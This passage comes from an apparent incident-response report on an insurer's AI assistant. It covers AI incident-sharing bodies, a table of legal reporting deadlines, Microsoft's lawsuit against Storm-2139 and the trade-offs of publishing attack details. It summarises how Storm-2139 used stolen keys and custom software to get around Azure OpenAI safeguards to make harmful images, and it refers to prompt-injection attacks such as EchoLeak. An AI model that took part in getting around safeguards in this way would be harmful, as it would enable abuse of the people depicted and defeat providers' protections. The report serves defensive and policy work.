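Several bodies collect such reports, but they serve different people. MITRE accepts cases for ATLAS, and CISA's playbook encourages companies to share information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has channels for sharing vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but takes no part in mandatory reporting. An insurer would normally reach the Forum only through the company that supplies its model. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports on a broader plan by an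 alliance of more than 120 organisations to share incidents and near misses involving AI agents. Including near misses would be valuable because companies have little reason to publicise failed attacks.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

Most of the insurer's legal duties come from laws on data and finance rather than laws on AI.

| Law | Who reports | First deadline | The insurer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
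| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Applies if the thief read claim files |
| EU financial resilience law (DORA) | Financial firms, including most insurers | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Applies if the incident counts as major |
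| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products | 24 hours | May apply to the filter's vendor |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Usually 15 days | Probably does not apply |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general models | Their developers | Without undue delay | The supplier's duty, for serious incidents |
| US state breach laws | Holders of residents' personal data | Varies | Applies if US residents' data leaked |
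| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Very unlikely to apply |

The reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, although most of the Act applies only from December 2027. They cover actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A filter that a vendor sells as software may count as a product on the market, but an assistant that the insurer built only for its own use does not.

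The AI Act has limited relevance to an assistant that settles windscreen claims. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that settles windscreen claims, so the EU's move to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 doesn't affect the assistant. Developers of the most capable general models have had reporting duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

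In the United States, all 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns much rarer events, such as a loss of control over a frontier model that injures someone. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for AI developers to report incidents but is not due to take effect until January 2027.

Several of these duties depend on whether the thief read anybody's data, which the insurer may not know at first. Deadlines usually start when an organisation learns of a breach, so poor logs can delay the report as well as the investigation. CoSAI recommends getting legal advice because one incident can fall under several laws with different deadlines.

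### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A victim can also go to court. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia. According to its complaint and later statements, a group it calls Storm-2139 had collected customers' login keys for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, some of which had been exposed publicly. The group built software that used the keys to get around the service's safeguards, then resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

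Microsoft cancelled the access it had identified and added safeguards, but the group could look for more keys. A court let Microsoft seize a website at the centre of the operation, which disrupted the service and gave investigators evidence. After Microsoft unsealed the court papers in January 2025, the group's members began to speculate about who was behind each online name. Some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and members posted the lawyers' personal details. In February Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

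The lawsuit affected things that a filter could not, including the group's website and its members' confidence in one another. It did not end the trade, and in November 2026 the NCSC was still reporting that attackers bought access to AI models from illegal resellers. A civil judgment is also hard to enforce against people in other countries, and few companies have as many lawyers and investigators as Microsoft.

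The insurer would do better to go to the police and the banks, because it knows where the nine payouts went, and money mules are easier to find than the person who wrote the instruction. Either kind of case needs records that a court will accept, so staff should note who copied each file, when, and where they kept it.

### Publishing the details

After the repair, the insurer has to decide how much to tell others. Publishing details lets other companies check their own systems and lets outsiders check the victim's account. It also pressures suppliers to fix flaws they might otherwise ignore. The disputes over Lilli have lasted partly because neither CodeWall nor McKinsey has published enough evidence to settle them.

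But details help attackers too, as the spread of the Instagram method on Telegram showed. Publishing text that beats a base model and filter shared by several insurers would give every reader the part of the attack that can be reused against each of them.

The risk of publishing an attack depends largely on whether a fix exists. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers before the researchers published, so readers could learn how the attack worked but not use it on Copilot. When the weakness is in how a model follows instructions, the supplier may only be able to make the attack less likely to work. Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks on strong models often work on weaker ones, which some companies will still be running years later.

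The results from Peng and colleagues strengthen the case for sharing an attack's exact wording with people who run filters, since one example can be enough to block many similar attacks. The insurer can send them the wording privately and publish how the text got in, what the assistant did, which records revealed it and which control stopped the loss. Small firms that belong to no sharing group would have only the public report. They would still learn from it to pay only verified accounts, which they can do without seeing the thief's text.
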